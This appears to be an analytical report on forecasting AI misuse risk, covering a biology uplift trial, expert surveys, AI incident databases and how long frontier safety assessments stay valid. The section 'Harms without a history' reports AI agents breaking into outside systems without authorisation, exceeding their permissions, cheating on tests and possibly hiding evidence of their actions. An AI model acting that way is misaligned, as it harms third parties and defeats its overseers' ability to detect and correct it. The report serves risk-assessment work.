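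Those 29 may have been more able than the rest, which would make 41% too optimistic for novices in general. But the models' wrong advice clearly held some people back, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. Upgrading the model can remove bad advice, though it would not fix a lack of manual skill. The trial is therefore good evidence about mid-2025 but much weaker evidence about late 2026.

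### How forecasters misjudged the trial

Parry and colleagues had asked their 77 forecasters to predict the trial before anyone outside it knew the results. These are the median forecasts of the share who would complete the three core tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

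The median biosecurity expert fell between the other two groups. All three groups overestimated the novices and expected the models to help. The overall median forecast for the internet-only group is not clearly wrong, because a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about one time in eleven. The forecast for people with models is much harder to reconcile with the result. At a true rate of 27%, about 21 of the 77 should have succeeded, and the chance of four or fewer successes is around one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, that chance is less than 1%.

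The virologists knew the most about the work, but their forecasts were the furthest off, and they may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. However, the ratio between their two medians is 1.3, close to the pooled estimate of 1.4, whereas the ratio for all forecasters is 2.3. The virologists therefore seem to have misjudged the novices more than the models. There were only 17 virologists, so the differences between the groups could be noise, and Parry and colleagues warn against firm conclusions.

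Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Their median risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, although Parry and colleagues write that most forecasters revised slightly downwards. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

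The forecasters' response was modest for such a large surprise, but it may be reasonable, because novices are only one source of risk and the question also covered laboratory accidents, many of which would have nothing to do with AI. Their answers about hypothetical future trials fit this explanation. The median risk estimate was 0.3% if a repeat in 2026 found that 5% of novices with models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% succeeded, and 1.3% if 50% did. A tenfold increase in novices' success therefore went with only about a fourfold increase in estimated risk.

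After seeing the first trial, experts predicted that 7% of people with access to models would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. This is close to a persistence forecast, and it could be too low if much of the original failure came from errors that newer models no longer make.

### Forecasts of benchmarks in 2026

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025 it asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

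A model had reached the score the experts expected in 2030 by about the start of 2026. However, a reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. A model with a true success rate of 14% would get five or more right about one time in twenty. The benchmark's problems also change over time, and a later set may be harder. The forecasting question is about the best score, so it will resolve at 33% or above regardless of later results, but this single result is stronger evidence that the forecast was wrong than it is of the model's ability. The institute found errors in the same direction in an earlier study of three other benchmarks.

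The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizons are more informative because they include a starting point. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. This exceeded the public's median forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

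Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, which matches METR's trend since 2019. A four-month doubling time would have given a forecast of about 6.4 hours. The experts therefore projected the older, slower trend, and they also seem to have expected growth to slow further. The median expert expected a model to reach eight hours in 2030, and growth from 3.4 to 8 hours between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030 implies a doubling time of more than three years. These medians come from separate questions, so perhaps no single expert held both views. One new model is also not enough evidence to establish the growth rate.

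### From benchmark scores to misuse

The biology results don't support using the growth of benchmark scores, which developers measure all the time, as a simple proxy for the growth of misuse risk. These results are the best available test of that idea. The models that novices in the trial could use included o3, which had matched the virologists.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, sets the trial beside a study of novices who did biological tasks on a computer. With models, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone. The advantage shrinks as the task gets closer to a real attack:

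| What researchers measured | Result with AI |
|---|---|
| A model answering virology questions alone | o3 beat 94% of experts in their own specialties |
| Novices on computer-based tasks | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Novices on a typical laboratory task | 1.4 times as likely to succeed (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Novices on the three core tasks together | 0.79 times as likely to succeed (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Attacks on the feared scale | None, so no rate to compare |

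The first figure comes from a post by one of the trial's authors, published by METR (2026). The tasks, people and models differ from row to row, so the table doesn't show how much of the advantage is lost at each step. Even the last trial result leaves out a good deal, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had already argued that information is only one part of the chain and that nobody had good models of how it leads to harm.

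Benchmark growth still matters, because a model that gives correct advice is more dangerous than one that doesn't. A novice trial may miss the people who matter most. Someone with biological training can ask better questions and notice wrong answers, so experts may gain from AI before novices do. As METR acknowledges, the trial's participants may also have been slow to learn how to use the models, which would make the result an underestimate. But risk can't be assumed to rise in step with benchmark scores. Estimating how much it rises would require repeating the trial with newer models and comparing the results.

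The trial took a team of four more than a year to set up and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR's post therefore recommends running trials about every six months and using benchmarks for each release in between. Meanwhile, developers rely on smaller studies. For instance, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the company's new model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus more than an existing model did. The test involved few people and no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant. Reflection's laboratory trials are still at an early stage.

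Many older studies were small too. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two laboratory trials from 2025 with eight and ten participants. Trials of that size can't distinguish a harmless model from one that doubles a novice's chances of success.

### What surveys can show, and where they mislead

Surveys are useful for finding out what experts believe and what evidence would change their minds, but they are much less reliable as a source of absolute probabilities. Because Parry and colleagues recorded their forecasts before the trial, nobody could claim afterwards that its result had been obvious. The conditional answers show which capabilities experts regard as most dangerous, which helps a developer choose what to measure.

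The outbreak forecasts in Parry and colleagues' first survey varied widely around the median, with the middle half ranging from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The range narrowed considerably after the forecasters had seen the trial's result and each other's answers. They may have learned something or simply moved towards the group, and their agreement doesn't show that the forecasts were accurate, because nobody has observed such an event. The forecasters who best predicted the trial's result gave lower risks than the rest, but predicting how students will perform in a laboratory is a different skill from predicting a rare catastrophe.

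Forecasts also depend on who is surveyed. The experts in the July 2025 study came from leading molecular biology laboratories, biosecurity workshops and think tanks. People who choose to work on biosecurity may be both more worried about it and better informed than other biologists, and a survey can't separate these two effects.

The wording of some questions makes the forecasts easy to misread. When no outside measurement can settle a matter, panel members are sometimes asked to forecast what share of the panel will hold a certain view in a future year. An answer of 30% then means that the forecaster expects 30% of the panel to hold that view, not that the event has a 30% chance of happening. The Forecasting Research Institute revised a report on the panel after a reader pointed out an error involving a question of this kind.

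The time period is just as easy to misread. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cited expert estimates of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 for an AI-related catastrophe. The first figure covers several years and a different event, so it is not comparable with the 0.3% for a human-caused epidemic. Averaged over their periods, both estimates come to a little under 0.1% a year. The annual risk is thus almost stationary over a quarter of a century, even though the experts expect AI to keep improving. They may believe that defences will keep pace, or they may not have compared their two answers.

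The institute cited those estimates when it launched a dashboard of risk forecasts made by language models. It can update these forecasts far more often than a survey. Astral Codex Ten reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that the institute found models from about a year earlier significantly worse at conditional ones. Frequent updates would keep the assumed dates current but would not supply the missing evidence about how often a more capable model leads to an attack.

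## Counts of AI incidents and misuse over time

Incident databases record harms that have already happened, so they might partly show how often people use AI to cause harm, which expert surveys can't. The two best-known public ones are the AI Incident Database, which relies on contributions from the public, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both draw mainly on news reports, so it is hard to tell a trend in harm from a trend in news coverage.

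### From event to entry

The AI Incident Database counts alleged harms and near misses in which an AI system played a part. The OECD monitor separates incidents, where AI led to harm, from hazards, where it plausibly could have. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 the database held 1,460 incidents and the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

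Much of that gap probably comes from how the two collect reports. Contributors send articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors group those about the same event into one entry. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from just 123 named people. The OECD monitor takes clusters of articles from a news platform, and language models classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard or neither. It processes news in a rolling four-day window, so it can count the same event again when an article about a lawsuit appears months later.

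Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that an incident must pass through to enter a database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it. The people who run the database then have to find the report and decide that it fits their definition. A shocking chatbot reply that goes viral passes easily, but a credit-scoring system that slowly penalises some postcodes in a country with little English-language press probably never appears.

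Duplicates can have a large effect on a trend. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm, or failing to discourage it, and found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The apparent growth fell from almost tenfold to threefold, and four cases are too few to estimate a trend.

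Entries also differ greatly in the number of victims they cover. The AI Incident Database had 21 entries for 2025 about investment scams that use deepfakes (realistic AI-generated images, video or voices). Together they described between 23 and 970,166 victims.

### Correcting for reporting delay

Recent months always look quieter than they were, because some of their incidents have not yet reached the database. A trend fitted to the raw counts will therefore tend to bend downwards at the end. The usual correction, called nowcasting, divides each recent count by the share of incidents that normally arrive within the time elapsed:

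$$\hat{y}_t = \frac{y_t}{F(a_t)}$$

Here $y_t$ is the number of incidents recorded so far for month $t$, $a_t$ is the time since that month, and $F(a_t)$ is the share of incidents that enter the database within that time. If 40% of incidents usually enter the database within a month and it holds 8 from last month, the estimated total for that month is $8/0.4 = 20$.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied this correction to two kinds of incident from the AI Incident Database. For self-driving cars, the fitted curve implies that half the reports arrive within about 17 days, but the average delay in the data was 170 days because a few reports took years. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day, and 97.7% of incidents appeared within four months.

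The correction adds noise where there are the fewest data. Abraham and colleagues allowed it to multiply the latest month's deepfake count by up to five, so one extra article could add up to five incidents to the estimate. The correction also assumes that delays stay the same. Some deepfake incidents from before 2019 took years to reach the database, and applying those delays to recent months would inflate the recent counts and show growth that didn't happen.

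### A trend in self-driving incidents

Abraham and colleagues analyzed 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, an average of about 0.6 a month. More than half the months had none. They fitted a log-linear trend using a negative binomial model, which allows for clustered counts, and found a rate ratio of 1.436 (p = 0.007) per standard deviation of the dates, or about 37 months. On this estimate, the expected count grows by 43.6% every 37 months, which is equivalent to 12% a year (95% interval 3% to 22%), and doubles about every six years.

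This trend is less certain than its p-value suggests. When Abraham and colleagues counted incidents by report date instead of incident date, the trend was downward. They also report a straight-line fit with a slope of 0.006 incidents a month and a p-value of 0.775, which would mean no detectable trend. But over the whole period that slope gives about the same increase as the log-linear fit, and the counts vary so little between months that it should be clearly significant. The 0.775 may come from another version of the data.

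For their forecast, they used a different model, ARIMA(0,1,1). The middle number means that it works with changes from one month to the next, and the last means that it corrects each forecast using part of the previous month's error. With their fitted values, the forecast is

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = \hat{y}_t + 0.046\,(y_t - \hat{y}_t)$$

Each new month moves the forecast by only 4.6% of the difference between that month's count and the forecast. In February 2025 there were 4 incidents after the correction for delay, which raised the forecast from about 0.65 to 0.8 a month. The forecast is the same 0.8 for each of the next 12 months because this version of the model has no term for growth. In practice, this constant rate is based on a long average that gradually gives less weight to older data.

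The 95% interval runs from −0.9 to 2.5 incidents a month, although the number of incidents can't be negative. The lower end falls below zero because the model assumes that errors follow a bell curve, so the interval extends equally far, about 1.7, on either side of the forecast of 0.8. A Poisson model with an average of 0.8 would give a range of 0 to 3. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend count models such as the negative binomial for statements of probability.

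The ARIMA model implies about 10 incidents over the following year, while extending the log-linear trend gives about 14. A yearly count of that size varies by three or four through chance alone, so a full year of new data would provide little evidence about which was right.

California's collision records provide a better test of the database, because the state requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days. The monthly counts in the two sources were only weakly correlated (0.12). After the taxi company Cruise suspended its cars in October 2023, its collisions in the state's records fell to almost zero. The database showed slightly more self-driving incidents in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, because press coverage had jumped. The increase in incidents was not statistically significant, but a forecaster using only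 the database could not have known that Cruise's cars were off the road.

### Forecasting the yearly total

In late 2025 a small team forecast the AI Incident Database's yearly total up to 2030. They fitted a Poisson regression to the yearly counts, with a change of slope in 2021 and extra weight on recent years. They used a multinomial logistic regression to divide each year's total among seven kinds of risk. To get 90% intervals, they ran many simulations with varied growth and shares.

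In a backtest, the team forecast each year from 2022 to 2024 using only the years before it. The model missed by 15.7 incidents on average, or 10.6%, compared with 26.4 for their baseline. That baseline was not a constant rate, however. It took the average of the last three years and scaled it up by recent growth. A persistence forecast would have done much worse than either:

| Year | Recorded | Team's model | Team's baseline | Persistence |
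|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 128 | 98 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 160 | 149 |

The model beat the baseline only in 2024. In 2022 it missed by 7 incidents and the baseline by about 3. Simply repeating the 52% growth from 2022 to 2023 gives 227 incidents for 2024, an error of 12 compared with the model's 11. The backtest is fair evidence that growth was worth including, but it doesn't show that the model's added complexity helped.

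The intervals are even less informative. All three outcomes fell inside them, but the team had adjusted the width so that they would, and the intervals were on average about 1.7 times as wide as the counts themselves. Three years are also too few to test the intervals' coverage.

The team projects 1,902 incidents in 2030, with an interval of roughly 1,250 to 2,500. They describe this as a 6- to 11-fold increase, which is relative to the 215 incidents in 2024. Relative to their forecast of 302 for 2025, the increase is 4- to 8-fold. The method also prevents the projected total from falling, regardless of the data.

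The first months after the team's data ended fit its forecast growth reasonably well. The database held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025 and 1,460 by mid-2026, a pace of roughly 370 to 450 a year, depending on the exact date of the later count. The team had forecast 302 for 2025 and 438 for 2026. Some of the new entries may describe older events, so this comparison tests how fast contributors add incidents more than how fast incidents happen. The team noted that one person had compiled half of the reports. If that person stopped, the count could drop sharply even if harm rose.

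### Persistence and trend for deepfakes

Deepfakes have the longest record of any single kind of misuse in this section. Abraham and colleagues collected 296 incidents between March 2017 and September 2025, including fraud and fake images of celebrities. They divided the period into five parts using an algorithm that detects changes in level.

Their monthly averages allow a rough backtest. The persistence forecast for each part is the average of the part before. The trend projection takes the growth between the two previous parts, measured from midpoint to midpoint, and continues it to the middle of the next one:

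| Period | Incidents a month | Persistence | Trend projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 to June 2020 | 0.2 | | |
| July 2020 to September 2021 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| October 2021 to December 2022 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| January 2023 to January 2025 | 6.7 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| February to September 2025 | 13.2 | 6.7 | 43 |

For the last row, the average had risen from 0.7 to 6.7 over the 20 months between midpoints, or about 12% a month. Another 16.5 months of growth at that rate would multiply it by about 6.4, to 43.

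The persistence forecast was too low every time, by a factor of almost ten for the period from January 2023. The trend projection was closer for the two middle forecasts, though it still missed most of the jump in 2023. It then extrapolated from that jump and overshot by a factor of three. Across the three periods that both methods forecast, the typical error is a factor of 3.5 for persistence and 2.7 for the trend. The test exaggerates both methods' errors because the algorithm set the period boundaries in hindsight, at the points where the data changed.

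For the year after September 2025, persistence gives 13 incidents a month and the same trend arithmetic gives 20. Abraham and colleagues ran three more elaborate models on the monthly data:

| Model | Forecast, incidents a month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 2.6 | 0 to 6 |
| ARIMA(1,1,1) | 8.8 | 5 to 12 |
| Prophet | 16.4 | 12 to 21 |

A Gaussian process fits a smooth curve that returns to the long-run average when it runs out of data, and the average over all 103 months was 2.9 a month. Prophet, a forecasting program, extends the recent trend. The two models' intervals don't overlap, so each interval describes the uncertainty only if its model's assumption about growth is correct. Abraham and colleagues suggest using the average of the forecasts, 9.3 a month, as a central figure for planning, but also recommend planning for several scenarios. The second suggestion is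 better, because averaging a forecast that the surge has ended with a forecast that it will continue doesn't describe either situation.

### When incidents double and the rate falls

Even a perfect count of incidents would mix the danger of each use with the amount of use. The number of entries in a database is roughly

$$N = U \times r \times q$$

where $U$ is the number of users, $r$ the number of incidents per user and $q$ the share of incidents that become entries. Suppose a chatbot grows from 10 million users to 40 million in a year, and recorded incidents double from 100 to 200. If $q$ hasn't changed, recorded incidents have fallen from 10 per million users to 5, so the product is half as dangerous to each user while doing twice as much harm in total. But if journalists had lost interest and reported only half as large a share as before, the true rate per user would not have changed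 at all.

Self-driving cars show the same pattern in real data. American regulators received 537 crash reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second, so crashes fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The 2025 mileage is extrapolated from company announcements, but it would have to be too high by a factor of about 1.7 for the crash rate not to have fallen.

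In this example, "assume no change" could mean the same number of crashes or the same rate per mile. The same number would have given a forecast of 537 for 2025, which was too low by a factor of 1.9. A forecaster using the same rate, who would also have needed to know the mileage in advance, would have predicted about 1,760, which was too high by a factor of 1.7.

For most AI harms, nobody publishes the number of uses in which the harm could have occurred. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate this number for chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm in the United States. They estimate that such conversations tripled from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those with a bad response from the chatbot grew from 2.4 million to 4 million. On these figures, the share of bad responses fell from 60% to about a third. However, that fall comes entirely from OpenAI's own test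 results for successive models, which the estimate applies to every chatbot. The tests used especially difficult conversations, so 60% is probably far too high for ordinary ones. A fall in the share is plausible, but the estimate of it doesn't use counts of real incidents.

To estimate deepfake use, Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of eight open-source deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. They also adjusted for media attention, measured by Google searches for "deepfake". The last eight months of their data had the highest counts, but after both adjustments these were close to the historical average. The researchers say this might mean lower risk, or only that the denominator had grown faster than the count. The second explanation is hard to rule out because GitHub bookmarks don't measure how many fakes people make and leave out anyone who uses a commercial app.

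Trends in deliberate attacks are the hardest to estimate because attackers don't announce how often they try, and failed attempts mostly go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms. In Verizon's yearly reports on data breaches, the number at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while the number across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to noise and to changes in which organisations share data with Verizon.

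### Changes in reporting and classification

Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, while losses rose by about 32%. Mengesha and colleagues cite older surveys in which only 4.8% of fraud victims complained to a government body or a consumer organisation. If that share had risen to 7.3%, it would account for the whole increase in complaints even if the number of victims had stayed the same. The FBI gave AI its own section for the first time in the 2025 report, with about 4,400 investment-fraud complaints that mentioned it. There is no comparable figure for 2024, so the series that matters most for AI misuse can't yet show a trend.

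Counts by category can also change because incidents are classified inconsistently. Researchers at MIT use a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by type of risk and severity, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested how reliable this is. Two experts who rated the same ten incidents agreed only modestly on severity, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The best language model gave the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time on average, and the least consistent did so 69% of the time.

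MIT plans to reclassify the whole database with a newer model and revised instructions, which should improve the data. A trend fitted only to the new labels would be fine, but adding next year's figures to a chart made with the old labels could produce an apparent rise in fraud caused by the change of model.

A category's share of incidents is sometimes more useful than its count, because growth in reporting that affects every category equally doesn't change the share. In data from MIT, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a larger share of recorded incidents each year from 2021 to 2025. This is better evidence of a real shift than a rising count would be, though the share would also rise if editors became more interested in scams than in biased algorithms.

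### Harms without a history

In 2026, AI developers' own agents took serious unauthorised actions, including breaking into outside organisations' systems. Globaia, which compiles a public record of AI incidents, lists one of these cases along with an investigation by METR and Redwood Research. A forecaster counting earlier break-ins of this kind at the end of 2025 would have recorded zero for every year.

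A trend model cannot estimate a slope from a record with no events. The best-fitting constant rate is zero, and any growth rate fits equally well because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. For five years without an event, the rule of three gives only an upper bound on a constant rate, about 0.6 events a year at 95% confidence. That bound also assumes that the sixth year will resemble the first five, but for most of those years agents were too weak to break into anything.

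The first event makes the problem worse because a log-linear model fitted to counts of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 has no finite best slope. A steeper slope always fits better, since it puts more of the probability on the final year. Software will either report that the fit failed or return an enormous growth rate.

The model can run if the new harm is put into a broader category, but it then forecasts the category's total rather than the new harm. The 2030 projection gives 59 incidents for 2026 in the category of AI system safety and failures, up from 42 in 2025. A break-in by a developer's AI agents and a chatbot's faulty advice would each count as one incident in that total.

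A developer can learn more by counting less serious events of the same kind, such as agents exceeding their permissions or cheating during a test, because these happen often enough to fit a trend. Ajeya Cotra, whom Globaia quotes on the incident, compared its seriousness with that of cheating by AI models six months earlier. To forecast break-ins from the trend in minor violations, the developer still has to guess how many of them correspond to one break-in, and that ratio may change as agents improve. Cotra also warned that a later group of agents could hide the evidence of its actions. The number of recorded incidents could then fall while the danger grew.

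## How long a deployment risk assessment stays valid

Incident counts rise only after harm has happened, so a developer needs to work out in advance when a risk assessment will expire. Suppose testers measure a model's capability at level $m$, and the developer needs stronger safeguards at a higher level $L$. If the capability of the developer's best model doubles every $d$ months, it will reach the threshold after

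$$T = d \log_2 \frac{L}{m}$$

A threshold at four times the measured level is two doublings away. That margin lasts 14 months if the doubling time is seven months, eight months if it is four months, and about six months if it is 89 days. Estimates of the doubling time for time horizons have covered this range. A developer who plans on seven months when the true figure is four will keep relying on the assessment for six months after it expires.

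The formula needs a scale on which capability can double, such as the time horizon. Most developers describe their thresholds in words instead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, has a threshold for models that can significantly help people who have basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The developer has to judge which measured level matches such a description, and setting that level at twice the correct value adds one doubling time to the apparent margin.

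### What to subtract from the margin

The usable period is shorter than $T$. The true capability may be higher than the estimate, the developer may already have a better model that it has not released, and the next evaluation takes time. If the true level could be $u$ times the measured one, the period becomes

$$T_{\text{valid}} = d\left(\log_2\frac{L}{m} - \log_2 u\right) - t_{\text{unreleased}} - t_{\text{next}}$$

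METR's 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max extended to about 2.2 times its central estimate. That is 1.1 doublings, more than half of a fourfold margin. In its projection for OpenAI, METR also allowed 60 days for unreleased models. One month for the next evaluation is optimistic, since METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks. With these allowances, little of the margin remains:

| Doubling time | Fourfold margin | After measurement error | After two months for unreleased models and one for the next evaluation |
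|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 6.2 months | 3.2 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 3.6 months | 0.6 months |
| 89 days | 5.8 months | 2.6 months | Already expired |

In the last row, the developer would need stronger safeguards immediately. To keep an assessment valid for six months with the same allowances, the margin would have to be about fivefold at a doubling time of seven months, tenfold at four months and 18-fold at 89 days.

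These figures are cautious because they use the top of a 95% interval. With the central estimate, the last column would read 11, 5 and 2.8 months. A developer should state which estimate it used, since that choice can matter as much as the doubling time. The formula also assumes smooth growth, but capability rises in jumps as new models arrive, so one unusually strong model could cross the threshold well before the calculated date.

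### When an evaluation misses the threshold

The allowance for the next evaluation assumes that evaluators will notice if a model has crossed the threshold. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) describes two ways testing can fail: estimates of danger may become biased, or evaluators may discover a crossing late. It attributes both failures to uncertainty about how capabilities will develop and to competition between developers. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates the delay that a limited testing budget would cause.

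The simulation uses METR's data on time horizons. Bova assumed that the horizon doubles roughly every seven months and predicted a success curve for every three months from 2025 to 2030. For simplicity, he gave all the curves the same slope. He also estimated from the same data that a task costs about twice as much to run if it takes a person twice as long.

He defined a full evaluation as one that covers everything from tasks the model completes 90% of the time to tasks it completes 10% of the time. Let $x$ be a task's difficulty, measured as the base-2 logarithm of the seconds a person needs. If the test has $r$ tasks per unit of difficulty and a one-second task costs one unit, the full evaluation costs

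$$C = \frac{r}{\ln 2}\left(2^{x_{\max}} - 2^{x_{\min}}\right)$$

The hardest tasks account for most of this cost. An evaluator who can afford only a share $f$ of it drops those tasks first, which lowers the top difficulty to $x'$:

$$2^{x'} = f\,2^{x_{\max}} + (1-f)\,2^{x_{\min}}$$

On a success curve like GPT-5's, the full range of task lengths runs from one-fifteenth of the model's time horizon to 15 times the horizon. The longest task is about 1.5 times the horizon with 10% of the budget, and about a fifth of the horizon with 1%. At 1%, the model would complete nearly four in five of even the hardest remaining tasks.

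In each simulated evaluation, Bova drew tasks from the affordable range and compared two ways of measuring capability. One was METR's logistic estimator, with a threshold of $2^{20}$ seconds, or about 12 days. The other was a weighted sum of the success rates at each difficulty, with more weight on harder tasks, which Bova considers close to usual practice. He set its threshold at the score a model with a 12-day horizon would get on the full test.

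The weighted score worked well only with close to the full budget. As the budget shrank, it detected the crossing late and increasingly often missed it. The logistic estimator detected the crossing at about the right time even after large budget cuts.

Suppose a test has three levels with weights of 10, 15 and 20, and a model exactly at the threshold passes 90%, 50% and 10% of the tasks at those levels, respectively. It scores 9 + 7.5 + 2 = 18.5. If the evaluator drops the hardest level, the same model scores 16.5 and appears to be below the threshold. The logistic estimator instead locates the difficulty at which success starts to fall. Dropping the hardest tasks makes its estimate noisier but doesn't automatically lower it.

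The comparison favours the logistic estimator, because Bova generated the models' successes from logistic curves. In practice, METR's estimates became very imprecise once hard tasks were scarce. Bova's lag is also the median among runs that detected the crossing, so it leaves out the worst failures. His costs cover running the models but not paying people to attempt long tasks, though he suggests adding research time and staff budgets.

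His estimate implies that the cost of a full evaluation doubles whenever the time horizon does. A budget that just covers a full evaluation today would cover only about 30% of one in a year if the time horizon doubles every seven months, or 12.5% if it doubles every four.

### Changes in risk without a new model

The calculation so far is for a developer's newest model. A model already on the market doesn't improve at that rate, but people can learn to get more out of it with better software, better instructions or more computation per task.

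*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker could improve an AI agent. The team used an openly available model and tested it on security puzzles from a competition for high-school students. With eight hours on one high-end AI chip, and without a stronger model or outside help, they raised the agent's success rate by more than 40% relative to the baseline.

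The test set had only 36 puzzles, so the exact figure is uncertain. Additional attempts and longer runs also brought diminishing gains. Real targets may limit the gains further, because defenders can lock out an attacker after a few failures. Still, the budget was tiny compared with what a criminal group could afford.

Even a gain of this size could use up much of a safety margin. If a model's success rate on tasks of a given length rose from 50% to 70%, a 40% relative gain, a curve with GPT-5's slope would imply a time horizon almost three times as long. That is about 1.5 doublings, or three quarters of the two doublings in a fourfold margin. This is only a rough illustration, because the puzzles are not METR's tasks.

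Evaluators can capture some of these gains before release by working harder to bring out what the model can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Commission's code requires this. Evaluators must match the abilities of likely attackers, for example by adjusting the tools, prompts, fine-tuning and computation they use. Wei and colleagues reviewed published tests of OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These tests allowed repeated attempts, but the testers never retrained the model or reworked the agent's software as an attacker might.

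Attackers and safeguards also change. Anthropic expects its protections against chemical and biological misuse to keep meeting its recommended standard but gives no guarantee, because attackers continually adapt. The company said in 2024 that it planned to update its filters regularly with newly discovered attacks, on a policy page it has since updated (Anthropic, 2026). Such updates should reduce risk, while loosening a filter that blocks too many legitimate requests could increase it. Neither kind of change has an established trend, so the developer learns more by retesting the safeguards after each change than by extrapolating from the old result.

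### Rules that rely on the last measured level

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reviewed 12 company policies and found that most compare test results with a capability threshold. Each comparison describes the model at one date, and the policies differ in what the company must do before the next comparison.

Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Just before a new report appears, the previous assessment could therefore be seven months old. In that time, capability would double if its doubling time were seven months, grow 3.4-fold if it were four months, and grow more than fivefold if it were 89 days.

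Anthropic shortens the gap between reports with separate analyses of individual models. It must publish one when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly". If neither condition is met, the last assessment stands, which mostly amounts to assuming that risk stays level between reports.

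Its threshold for automated AI research is an exception. One way to reach it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress twice as fast as both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest such rate it has observed over at least three model generations. Automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. The word "expect" makes a forecast part of the threshold. Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold.

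OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also relies mainly on measured levels. OpenAI classifies dangerous capabilities as High or Critical and must secure a model rated High before deploying it. It reassesses models when new data emerge and uses automated tests to keep up with frequent updates, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A classification can therefore stand until someone finds evidence against it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework covering its obligations under European and Californian rules, but said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

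### Rules that require a projection

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) builds a projection into its alert thresholds. The company tests a new frontier model before its first external release. The alert thresholds are supposed to warn that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. If that assessment is $\tau$ months away, an alert threshold on a doubling scale would be

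$$A = L\,2^{-\tau/d}$$

If the next assessment is six months away, the alert threshold should be 55% of the critical level if capability doubles every seven months, 35% if it doubles every four months, and 24% if it doubles every 89 days. Google DeepMind (2024) promised to test often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level. The current framework allows the company to test more often or adjust the alert threshold if faster progress makes the buffer too small.

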